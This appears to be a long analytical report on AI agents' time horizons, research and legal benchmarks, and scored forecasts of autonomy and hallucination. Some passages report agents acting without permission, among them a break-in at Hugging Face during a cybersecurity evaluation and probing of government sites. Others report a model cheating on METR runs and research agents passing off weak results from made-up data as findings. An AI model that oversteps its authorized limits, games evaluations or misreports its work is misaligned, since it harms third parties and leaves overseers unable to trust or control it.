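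An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and further credits for experiments to write a conference-quality paper on each of two questions. It did all the engineering without human help. The researchers then graded the papers as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started well and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. They then rejected these ideas after testing them on small datasets they had picked or made up, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

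Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts, and across dozens of rounds the agent's own review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews listed many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. In this case, a more accurate report of their own work would not have made the papers good enough, because the agents had been told about the faults and still couldn't fix them.

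Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. To check whether the software around Opus 4.8 caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all of them again. Neither model is the newest, so the result may already be out of date. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that long, well-scored engineering tasks are a close substitute for research.

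OpenAI's claim about its research intern is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' result. OpenAI's agents receive well-defined tasks, and its researchers choose the questions and judge the results. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agent had to do both itself.

### Legal work that earns no credit

In law, a fabrication can make an otherwise finished document useless. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built a benchmark in which agents produce complete legal documents. LawNext (2026) describes a fictional example in which a company is buying a software firm for $458 million. The agent has to read eight contracts and other files, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The 57 grading criteria cover nine legal issues hidden in the files, and the memo fails if it misses any of them.

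Artificial Analysis runs its own version with 120 private tasks. Version 1.1, described in its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, introduced a rule that a document gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The check compares each document with the source files. Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that fabrications were a major factor in which documents lawyers preferred.

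| Model, at its highest setting | Criteria met | Material fabrications per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark meets a larger share of the criteria than any other model in the top 15 but scores less than half as much as the leader. If its fabrications fell on tasks at random, only about 19% of its documents would contain none (e^−1.68), which would cap its score at about 19% however well it did everything else. The same calculation gives a cap of 94% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The real caps depend on how much the fabrications cluster in particular documents, but Muse Spark could clearly produce more usable work by fabricating less.

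Comparing scores from before and after the rule doesn't show its effect. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* put Claude Fable 5 first with 14.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 with 7.5% each. The leading score is now higher despite the stricter rule, but the models are newer, and the tasks, criteria and judges have also changed. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two versions. A fair test would score the same documents with and without the rule.

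Fabrication is no longer the main obstacle for OpenAI's models. Astra for Law makes about one material fabrication in every 33 tasks but fails 79% of tasks, so nearly all of its failures must come from missed requirements. On a task with 57 criteria, meeting 94.4% of them leaves about three unmet. A small failure rate per criterion adds up over many criteria, just as a small error rate per step adds up over a long task.

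The pass-or-fail score probably understates how useful such a draft is, since a lawyer may need less time to add three missing points than to write the whole memo. But the lawyer doesn't know which points are missing, and finding them may require reading most of the contracts, which would use up much of the time the agent saved. Because everything has to be checked this way, an employer who can't tolerate many failures will rely on agents only for tasks much shorter than the agents' 50% horizon.

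### Agents that developers hold back

In 2026, developers also began to hold agents back because the agents had acted without permission. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* that it shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

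OpenAI's restrictions slowed work on its strongest models more than research as a whole. On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that fall. The delay to Astra may therefore have led to some progress elsewhere, though OpenAI doesn't measure how much.

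OpenAI paused again in September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked the pause to unauthorized activity by agents over the summer. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

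A model can therefore do more work alone and still reach no customers. More autonomy makes this kind of problem worse. An agent that keeps trying after a command fails will finish more tasks, but it may also keep trying when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. An agent that runs unsupervised for hours can also do more damage before anyone notices.

OpenAI released a successor in November, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so customers got an Astra model only about a month later than planned. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring, tightened its filters for dangerous requests, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, a first for one of its public models. The filters may still keep customers from using some of what the model can do in unrestricted tests,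 especially in cybersecurity.

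## Forecasts of agent autonomy since 2023, and how they turned out

Most forecasts published since 2023 of how well AI agents would do on software tasks with checkable results were too low. The best-known forecast that was too high was AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems go from automating all coding to surpassing human intelligence within a year.

### What goes into a forecast and what comes out

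The simplest forecasting method is to fit a line to the logarithms of dated measurements, such as METR's time horizons, and extend it to a future date. As with METR's doubling times, the result depends on which years are used to fit the line. Malo and colleagues extended METR's series in October 2026. When the line is fitted to models released since 2023, the 50% horizon reaches a 40-hour working week around December 2026 and a 167-hour working month around September 2027. When it is fitted to models released since 2019, both dates are about a year later. The 80% horizon reaches a working month between September 2028 and August 2030. They call these dates extrapolations of one benchmark, not forecasts of when agents will build dependable software.

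Unlike a time horizon, a percentage score has an upper limit, so a straight line through past scores eventually passes 100%. Some forecasters therefore first predict a general measure of ability from a model's release date, then use an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score on one test.

Expert panels base forecasts on people's judgment instead of a formula. Organisers put the same question to many specialists, or to "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events, and report the median answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes one such panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

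Panel results are easy to misread. In one question, panelists predicted how the panel would later judge the state of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, then corrected the wording after the blogger titotal pointed out the error. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most closely matches a "rapid" scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

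A scenario model produces a dated sequence of events from assumptions about computing power, research staff and how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses one to forecast an "Automated Coder", which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would need.

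One wrong input can ruin a forecasting model even when its other inputs are good. A reader's comment on Lifland's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on an older model by Ajeya Cotra, which assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and the real one to a 243-fold gain. Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one paper on an image-recognition task, where researchers had already made most of the easy gains.

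### Predicting benchmark scores from a release date

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six ways to predict the best models' benchmark scores. Two methods predicted scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the scores.

They tried two such measures. PC-1 is the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. As in chess, beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. If t is the release date, z the ability of the best model at that date and y its score on a benchmark, the two steps are:

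z = a + bt

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + dz))

Pimpale and colleagues estimated a and b from record-setting models only, and c and d from all models.

To check the methods, the researchers used them to predict the results of models already released. They split 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, for record-setting models on six tests.

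| Middle step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

PC-1 did slightly better than Elo, but nearly every public model has an Elo rating, so Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for the real forecast. They started from release dates because developers had mostly stopped publishing how much compute they used for training. An error of 9.5 points is respectable, though some of the test periods lasted only two months and the six tests didn't involve agents.

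The real forecast covered three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (40 cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering). On each RE-Bench problem, the starting code scores 0, a strong reference solution scores 1, and an agent that improves on the reference scores above 1.

For the first two benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for ordinary agents, which run in one plain scaffold with at most 50 messages, and for leading agents, which run in the best scaffolds on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the plain scaffold and 62% in the best one.

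| Benchmark | Forecast for ordinary agents, January 2026 | Forecast for leading agents, January 2026 | Best known score around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | About 81% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | Above 1 |

Both percentage scores are from Claude Opus 4.5. *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023) gives the SWE-bench figure in a self-review added 27 months after the original post. The other two results come from Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and Opus 4.5 solved 32.

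Converting the scores into dates shows how early or late each forecast was. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when leading agents would reach 90%, which gives a second point on each curve. The SWE-bench curve reached 81% around October 2025, so by January 2026 real agents were about three months behind. The Cybench curve reached 82% around July 2026, at least six months after Opus 4.5 did. On RE-Bench, the forecast had agents reaching a score of 1 in December 2026, but they had passed that score by the middle of January. Even that error was within the forecast's 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

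Two of the three forecasts were therefore too low, and Pimpale and colleagues had explained why this might happen. Almost all their data came from before reasoning models, so a method that used more computation per answer could put agents above the curve. They also noted that developers had put much less work into scaffolds for Cybench than for SWE-bench, which left more room for improvement on Cybench. The 54% forecast for ordinary agents on SWE-bench remains unscored, because a fair comparison needs a January 2026 model in the same plain scaffold.

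The 87% forecast may have been impossible to meet honestly. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, an honest agent could score at most about 84%, though some correct solutions may pass by luck. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores without any gain in skill. A six-point error on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence about the forecasting method.

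In a December 2024 survey, Cotra used her own judgment to forecast 2025 benchmark scores, and her predictions were too high on nearly all of them. The fitted curve, applied to some of the same tests two months apart from her forecasts, gave predictions that were too low. Her revenue forecast, however, was much too low. She expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, and the survey's organisers put it at $30.5 billion, though she suspects that their starting figure was too low.

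### A trend that later models left behind

Malo and colleagues tested how well a simple trend line would have predicted later models' performance. They fitted the line only to the record-setting models of 2023 and 2024, then compared its predictions with the results of the eight that followed. All eight had longer 50% horizons than the line predicted, and the median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6.

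A factor of 3.6 is about 1.85 doublings, or about a year of growth at METR's long-run rate. Someone who planned at the end of 2024 by extending the trend line would have expected the agents of 2025 and early 2026 to arrive about a year later than they did.

One lasting increase in the growth rate is enough to put every later model above the line, so the eight misses on the same side aren't eight independent tests. They are therefore weaker evidence than eight fair coins all landing heads, which happens once in 256 tries. The fitting period also began with the slow stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which flattened the line. Malo and colleagues add that the choice of models and the mix of tasks could have affected the result. The test gives good reason to distrust a growth rate estimated from a short period, but it doesn't show that every trend line will be too low.

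In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that AI agents would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5. Extending the trend from that model's release to the end of 2026 gives about 20 hours at METR's long-run rate, 40 at the rate since 2023 and 110 at the rate since 2024. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, close to the result at the slowest of these rates, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

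On 5 March, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, close to what the fastest rate gives. She based this partly on results for individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

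Forecasters also underestimated models that answer without written reasoning, which passed a 7-minute time horizon more than a year earlier than forecast.

### Five forecasts scored

The table compares forecasts by five people or groups. Besides the forecasts already described, it includes Thane Ruthenis's sceptical *A Bear Case* (March 2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the panel's answers from spring 2026.

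| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, October 2023 | In 2024, agents do basic computer tasks but fail on jobs longer than about half an hour. In 2025, coding models build basic apps | Coding and the half-hour limit were about right. Agents became useful for basic computer tasks in 2025 | Close, but up to a year early on computer use |
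| *A Bear Case*, March 2025 | Reinforcement learning helps only where answers are easy to check, and current methods never produce broad agents | Horizons on checkable software tasks grew about twelvefold in a year. Open-ended work lagged behind | Too low on software; main claim still open |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Fast progress in 2025, then full automation of coding in 2027 | Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later estimate was nearer 75% | Too fast |
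| Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | A best 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February and at least 16 by May | Probably too low, but hard to measure |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | A best 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too low |

The 2023 forecast came from someone at a robotics startup, who spent a few days on it and gave each prediction a 40% to 70% chance of being right. By the forecaster's own assessment, 13 of the 23 predictions for 2024 and 2025 (57%) leaned true. That is a good result, near the middle of the stated range, though the forecaster considered three of the six correct predictions for 2025 trivial. The worst error was predicting that models would keep learning by themselves after release. The forecast got the rough growth of agents' abilities right, but it did not mention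 reasoning models, its biggest omission, which came from the main change in how developers trained agents.

Ruthenis argued more fundamentally that language models solve problems close to those in their training data, whereas genuine agency means continuing to pursue a goal when a task has moved far beyond any memorised template. He wrote that if models had even the beginnings of real autonomy, the simplest Auto-GPT setup of early 2023 would have brought it out. He thought that agents failed once a software project became complex enough, and that larger models would improve on this only slowly.

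He was wrong on that last point, at least for METR's tasks, but the way agents improved partly supports his argument. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) attributes any recent gain in autonomy to Anthropic training its models specifically on autonomous tasks. Many people had hoped that better reasoning would make models autonomous without such training, but it didn't. METR's later finding that agents do badly on open-ended tasks also fits his view that reinforcement learning works mainly where a program can check the answer. Still, autonomy counts even if developers have to train models for it, so Auto-GPT's failure in 2023 was a poor guide to what the same kind of model could learn.

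Even Ruthenis was too optimistic about mathematics. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Cotra still expected a score of only about 80% on its first three tiers by the end of the year. Models improved faster than Cotra expected, and Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September. Ruthenis had written that the rest of his predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics, but saturating a benchmark falls far short of that.

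His main prediction, that current methods won't produce broad agents, extends into the 2030s. Readers disagreed about whether anything could refute it sooner. One complained that the observations he said would change his mind would come only once models were already generally intelligent. Another replied that a model could pass some of those tests without being generally intelligent, but conceded that we might therefore get no warning until the last moment.

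AI 2027 contained more numbers, which made it easier to grade. For each number, the graders calculated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, so 0.5 means half as fast. At a pace of 0.65, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. At 0.75, it takes 16 months.

The overall pace depends on how the graders average the 15 predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gets 58% to 66% when it averages within each category first. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders prefer the lower figures because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress than capability. That is sensible, but the 65% isn't precise, since the choice of method changes the result by up to 26 percentage points.

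At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. The graders also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which delays the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates assume that the rest of the scenario is right, which the events of 2025 could not test. A reader of the grading raised the same problem when he questioned the leap from coding tasks to real software engineering.

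The scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up better than its numbers. The graders judged it broadly accurate in describing agents as impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and in describing specialised coding agents as doing better than general assistants. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the graders estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

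The panel's forecast for METR's 80% horizon went out of date fastest. Its median of 3.4 hours was only 10% above the 3.1 hours in METR's data for a model released in April. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by 10% in about 16 days. The panelists answered in April and May, so many of them may not have seen the new measurement. Even so, their median left almost no room for growth in the remaining seven months of the year.

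Forecasters graded their own predictions in three of the five cases, and they choose whether to publish predictions that others can grade. FutureSearch charted how well-known forecasters changed their dates for the automation of most cognitive labour, but it could include only people who had published at least two precise forecasts, which most famous people in AI have not done. The record is therefore better evidence about careful forecasters than about the predictions that reach the public.

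### Why one panel still puts general AI at 2050

In the same spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across most kinds of intellectual work. The median superforecaster gave 2047. The wording of the question helps explain why these dates are so late when time horizons are doubling every few months.

The panel's definition requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date therefore depends on the occupation in which AI takes longest to reach that level, while METR's horizon measures work in software and a few related fields. A system could complete month-long programming tasks and still not meet the definition because it negotiates or teaches worse than a professional at that level.

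The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert sees roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters gave a median chance of 25% by 2048. The definitions differ, so the comparison is inexact, but superforecasters seem to expect AGI considerably sooner than they did in 2022.

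Definitions can move forecast dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Different wordings of one definition shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years.

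People also disagree when they use the same definition and measurements. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The survey asked what agents would achieve, and also gave respondents hypothetical results and asked how these would affect the speed of AI progress and society. They disagreed largely about these effects. Some people think that AI systems able to automate AI research would transform the economy, and others expect much smaller effects. A longer time horizon won't settle this, because both sides can accept that result and still disagree about its effects.

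The panel's 2050 forecast for AGI may still be too late. Its one near-term prediction about time horizons was too cautious, and panelists who underestimate this year's growth may also underestimate the next decade's. But we can't use the error on horizons to calculate how many years off the AGI date is, because most of the time until 2050 is due to work that METR does not measure.

### Why a date can move later while agents improve

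In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gave a median date of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI. That date had moved later while time horizons were growing rapidly.

The question has little to do with time horizons. It requires one system that can pass several set tests, including a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person) and an old Atari game, and somebody has to run those tests and announce the result. An agent gets no credit for completing 12 hours of software work. 80,000 Hours similarly criticizes Metaculus's stricter AGI question for requiring robotics, which lags behind other fields, but not long tasks or new scientific ideas. An AI could therefore meet the definition without being able to do most remote jobs, or the reverse.

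Such dates also move as time passes. Suppose forecasters always give the event a 30% chance of happening in the next year. The median date is then always about two years away, so after a year in which nothing happens, it has moved a year later, although nobody has become more pessimistic about the pace of progress.

Forecasters also revise their dates when progress differs from what they expected, so a later date on Metaculus is not evidence that agents stopped improving. If forecasters in early 2025 expected reasoning models to become capable general agents within months, even a fourfold rise in horizons could disappoint them. 80,000 Hours describes something like this in its account of why timelines lengthened during 2025. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually interested in AI, so their earlier dates may have been too early.

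### Scoring a forecast when the yardstick runs out

A three-year forecast needs a test that will still work in three years, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. METR's old task suite couldn't reliably measure more than 16 hours, so it couldn't reliably test Cotra's forecast of 24 hours. She knew that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

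A result above the limit should count as "at least 16 hours", and forecasters should be scored on how much probability they gave to that range. Cotra's percentiles imply roughly a 77% chance of a horizon above 16 hours, if her probabilities vary smoothly between them, so she deserves some credit. Somebody who had predicted 100 hours would deserve slightly more, but the result doesn't let us tell which of them was closer. Treating the limit as the measured value would be a mistake, because it would make the more cautious forecast look better however capable the agent was.

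If the testers replace the tasks, they need to run some of the same models on both versions. METR's last change of suite raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. If the same increase held at longer horizons, a forecast of 24 hours on the old suite would be equivalent to 37 hours on the new one. A forecaster can't know the conversion factor in advance but can say which suite will be used to judge the forecast and how to convert the result.

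The rule for counting runs in which a model cheats also has to be fixed beforehand, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can decide whether the forecast was right. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from less than half to more than eleven times Cotra's 24 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

Forecasts are easier to score when the quantity being predicted still has room to grow. The 80% horizon was about 3 hours when the 50% horizon had already passed 16 hours, so the Forecasting Research Institute's question remained easier to score than Cotra's. On a percentage test, a forecaster can predict when agents will pass 70% instead of their score in a given month. This avoids the last few points, where faulty test questions matter most.

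Cotra also predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, almost exactly in line with the existing trend. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September, so that forecast was nearly right. The index can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate, so it remains useful for longer than any single test. Based on her two forecasts, Cotra seems to have judged the general pace of progress well but underestimated how much longer the tasks would become.

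Even with new tasks, human working time may stop being a good measure of difficulty. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that a team can split a month-long project into parts but can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging job. An agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by giving the parts to copies of itself, and its measured horizon could jump with little improvement in the underlying model. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead of one person. The two times are nearly the same for METR's existing tasks but could differ greatly for a project of several months, so forecasters who use hours would have to specify which one they mean.

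## Forecasts that fabrication would end, and how they turned out

Forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly agents would improve at long software tasks. Several well-known people in the industry made the opposite mistake about fabrication, predicting that it would soon disappear or nearly disappear. None of them named a test, so whether each prediction was right depends on how rare fabrication has to be to count as gone.

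### The predictions and the bets

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the startup Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz describes the replies in *AI gets accurate*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of language models, said he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet. Marcus later wrote that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as still getting things wrong 20% of the time. That definition would make the prediction much easier to meet, but Marcus's account needs some caution because he had offered to bet against Suleyman.

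Marcus says in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would go away within three months, but then refused a bet of $100,000.

Sam Altman of OpenAI also gave an estimate in June 2023, when a professor in New Delhi who was trying to get AI systems to invent South Asian recipes asked him about hallucinated ones. As O'Brien (2023) reports in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*, Altman thought that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that "at that point we won't still talk about these". That meant between December 2024 and June 2025. He also told the audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth did.

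Crovitz predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up. Almost any improvement would count as beginning to stop. He reasoned that companies and governments pay for trustworthy information, so developers have every incentive to provide it. His company, NewsGuard, licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for this purpose. He didn't consider that most benchmarks create the opposite incentive by rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance.

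*AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024) covers an April 2024 panel where Raza Habib, a former Google AI research intern who co-founded the startup Humanloop, explained why he was optimistic about solving hallucinations. Habib said that a model's confidence matches its accuracy well until developers fine-tune it on human preferences. He reasoned that developers therefore only had to work out how to preserve a match the model had already learned. When pressed on how long this would take, he said, "Within a year."

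His premise was sound, since GPT-4's base model showed the same pattern. But calibration only helps a model decline questions it is unsure about, and doesn't supply the missing answers. Habib didn't think the problem had to be solved for the products to be useful, because people already use fault-tolerant software, such as search engines, which return a list of links instead of one answer.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, changed his position twice. In March 2024, he called hallucination solvable if the AI did research before it answered, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024). Later that year, he said AI needed to give answers that "you largely trust", which he thought was several years away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. In a CNBC interview in February 2026, he said, "AI became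 super useful, no longer hallucinating."

The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* calls Huang's claim false but allows that he may have meant "rarely". Mishra (2026), in *Jim Cramer Says Google's Gemini Messes Up His Location*, reports that the CNBC host Jim Cramer came away from a conversation with Huang around the same time with a figure of about 90% accuracy. The figure is second-hand, but it supports the weaker reading, since it implies that about one answer in ten is wrong.

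### "This isn't fixable"

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien in August 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable" and called it "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". A language model represents how likely different strings of words are, so it produces true and false sentences in the same way. When a sentence is correct, she said, "that is by chance".

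The argument's last step goes too far. If correct answers were a matter of chance, asking a model the same question twice would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, but a check of that kind removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA. The impossibility theorems don't support the argument either, because they rule out only a perfect record, and the lower bound from Kalai and colleagues applies only to base models.

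Bender also predicted that developers might tune models to be right more often, but that the remaining errors would probably be in obscure places where readers are less likely to notice them. This less famous prediction has held up better than any that gave a date. On HalluHard, web search removed most of the invented references but left many claims that the cited source didn't support. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) likewise finds that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch and that convincing false answers are the bigger problem.

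### What traders and researchers expected

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet is the crowd's estimate of how likely the event is. One of its markets asked whether hallucinations would be "a fixed problem" by the end of 2025. The price was 14% in February 2025, according to a list of related bets on Manifold's *By the year 2028, how will the Hallucination Problem have been solved*, and 5% by May. These traders were much more sceptical than Suleyman.

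Manifold's follow-up market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, has the same question as the earlier one, with a later deadline. Its creator set it up explicitly to test Bender's claim. The price fell from 58% in November 2024 to 45% in December 2025 and 40% in February 2026, so traders clearly didn't think hallucinations had been fixed in 2025.

Most of the fall from 58% to 40% could come from the passage of time rather than growing pessimism. If traders thought a fix equally likely in every month until the deadline, a 58% chance with 49 months left works out to about 1.7% a month. With 34 months left and no fix so far, the same monthly chance gives about 45%. Only the remaining five-point fall, to 40%, would then reflect a change of view.

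The 2028 price is also hard to interpret because the creator changed the criteria during a discussion with traders. He first wrote that the market would resolve "no" if he could copy a prompt and get a hallucination himself. He then accepted that a reputable report of a reduction of 95% or more from GPT-4 would be enough for "yes", counting the whole product, including web search. OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant than for an earlier model, and four successive cuts of that size would come to about 95%. The price therefore depends partly on how traders expect developers to measure and announce their progress.

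Researchers were sceptical too. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics and a fifth were students. Around 60% disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved.

The survey is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The report paraphrases the question, doesn't define "soon", and doesn't separate the people who expected a solution from those with no opinion. It also doesn't give the number of people who answered this part. Slightly over 55% answered the part on reasoning, and a similar share here would be about 260 people. Since 59% agreed that trustworthiness is ill-defined as currently formulated, many respondents were forecasting the solution of a problem they thought had not been properly stated. Some suggested that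 work should focus on risk and mitigation instead of on "solving" trustworthiness.

### Three meanings of "eliminated"

People who say that fabrication is gone might mean that it is rare in ordinary use, rare on hard questions even without web search, or rare enough for users to stop checking. For the first two, a reasonable threshold is one wrong answer or claim in 20, though the predictions don't set one. The table applies each meaning to the four main predictions.

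| Prediction | Due | Rare in ordinary use | Rare on hard questions without search | Rare enough to need no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habib: solved "within a year" | April 2025 | Unclear | False | False |
| Altman: "a much, much better place" | June 2025 | Unclear | False | False |
| Suleyman: "largely eliminated" | End of 2025 | Probably true | False | False |
| Huang: "no longer hallucinating" | February 2026 | Probably true | False | False |
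| All four, judged in late 2026 | | Probably true of the best models | True of a few models on one test | False where mistakes are costly |

The verdicts on ordinary use are based mainly on two results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Models in that family had fabrication rates as low as about 1% of claims on well-documented topics. With web search, GPT-5 answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Habib's and Altman's deadlines came before that release, and Suleyman's may have too, if "by 2025" meant before the start of 2025.

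Even a 1% rate may not seem rare to someone who reads long answers. If each of the 50 claims in an answer independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Products can also do far worse than the best models. In August 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* reported that the betting site's AI-written news timelines were full of fabrications, including references to news stories that don't exist.

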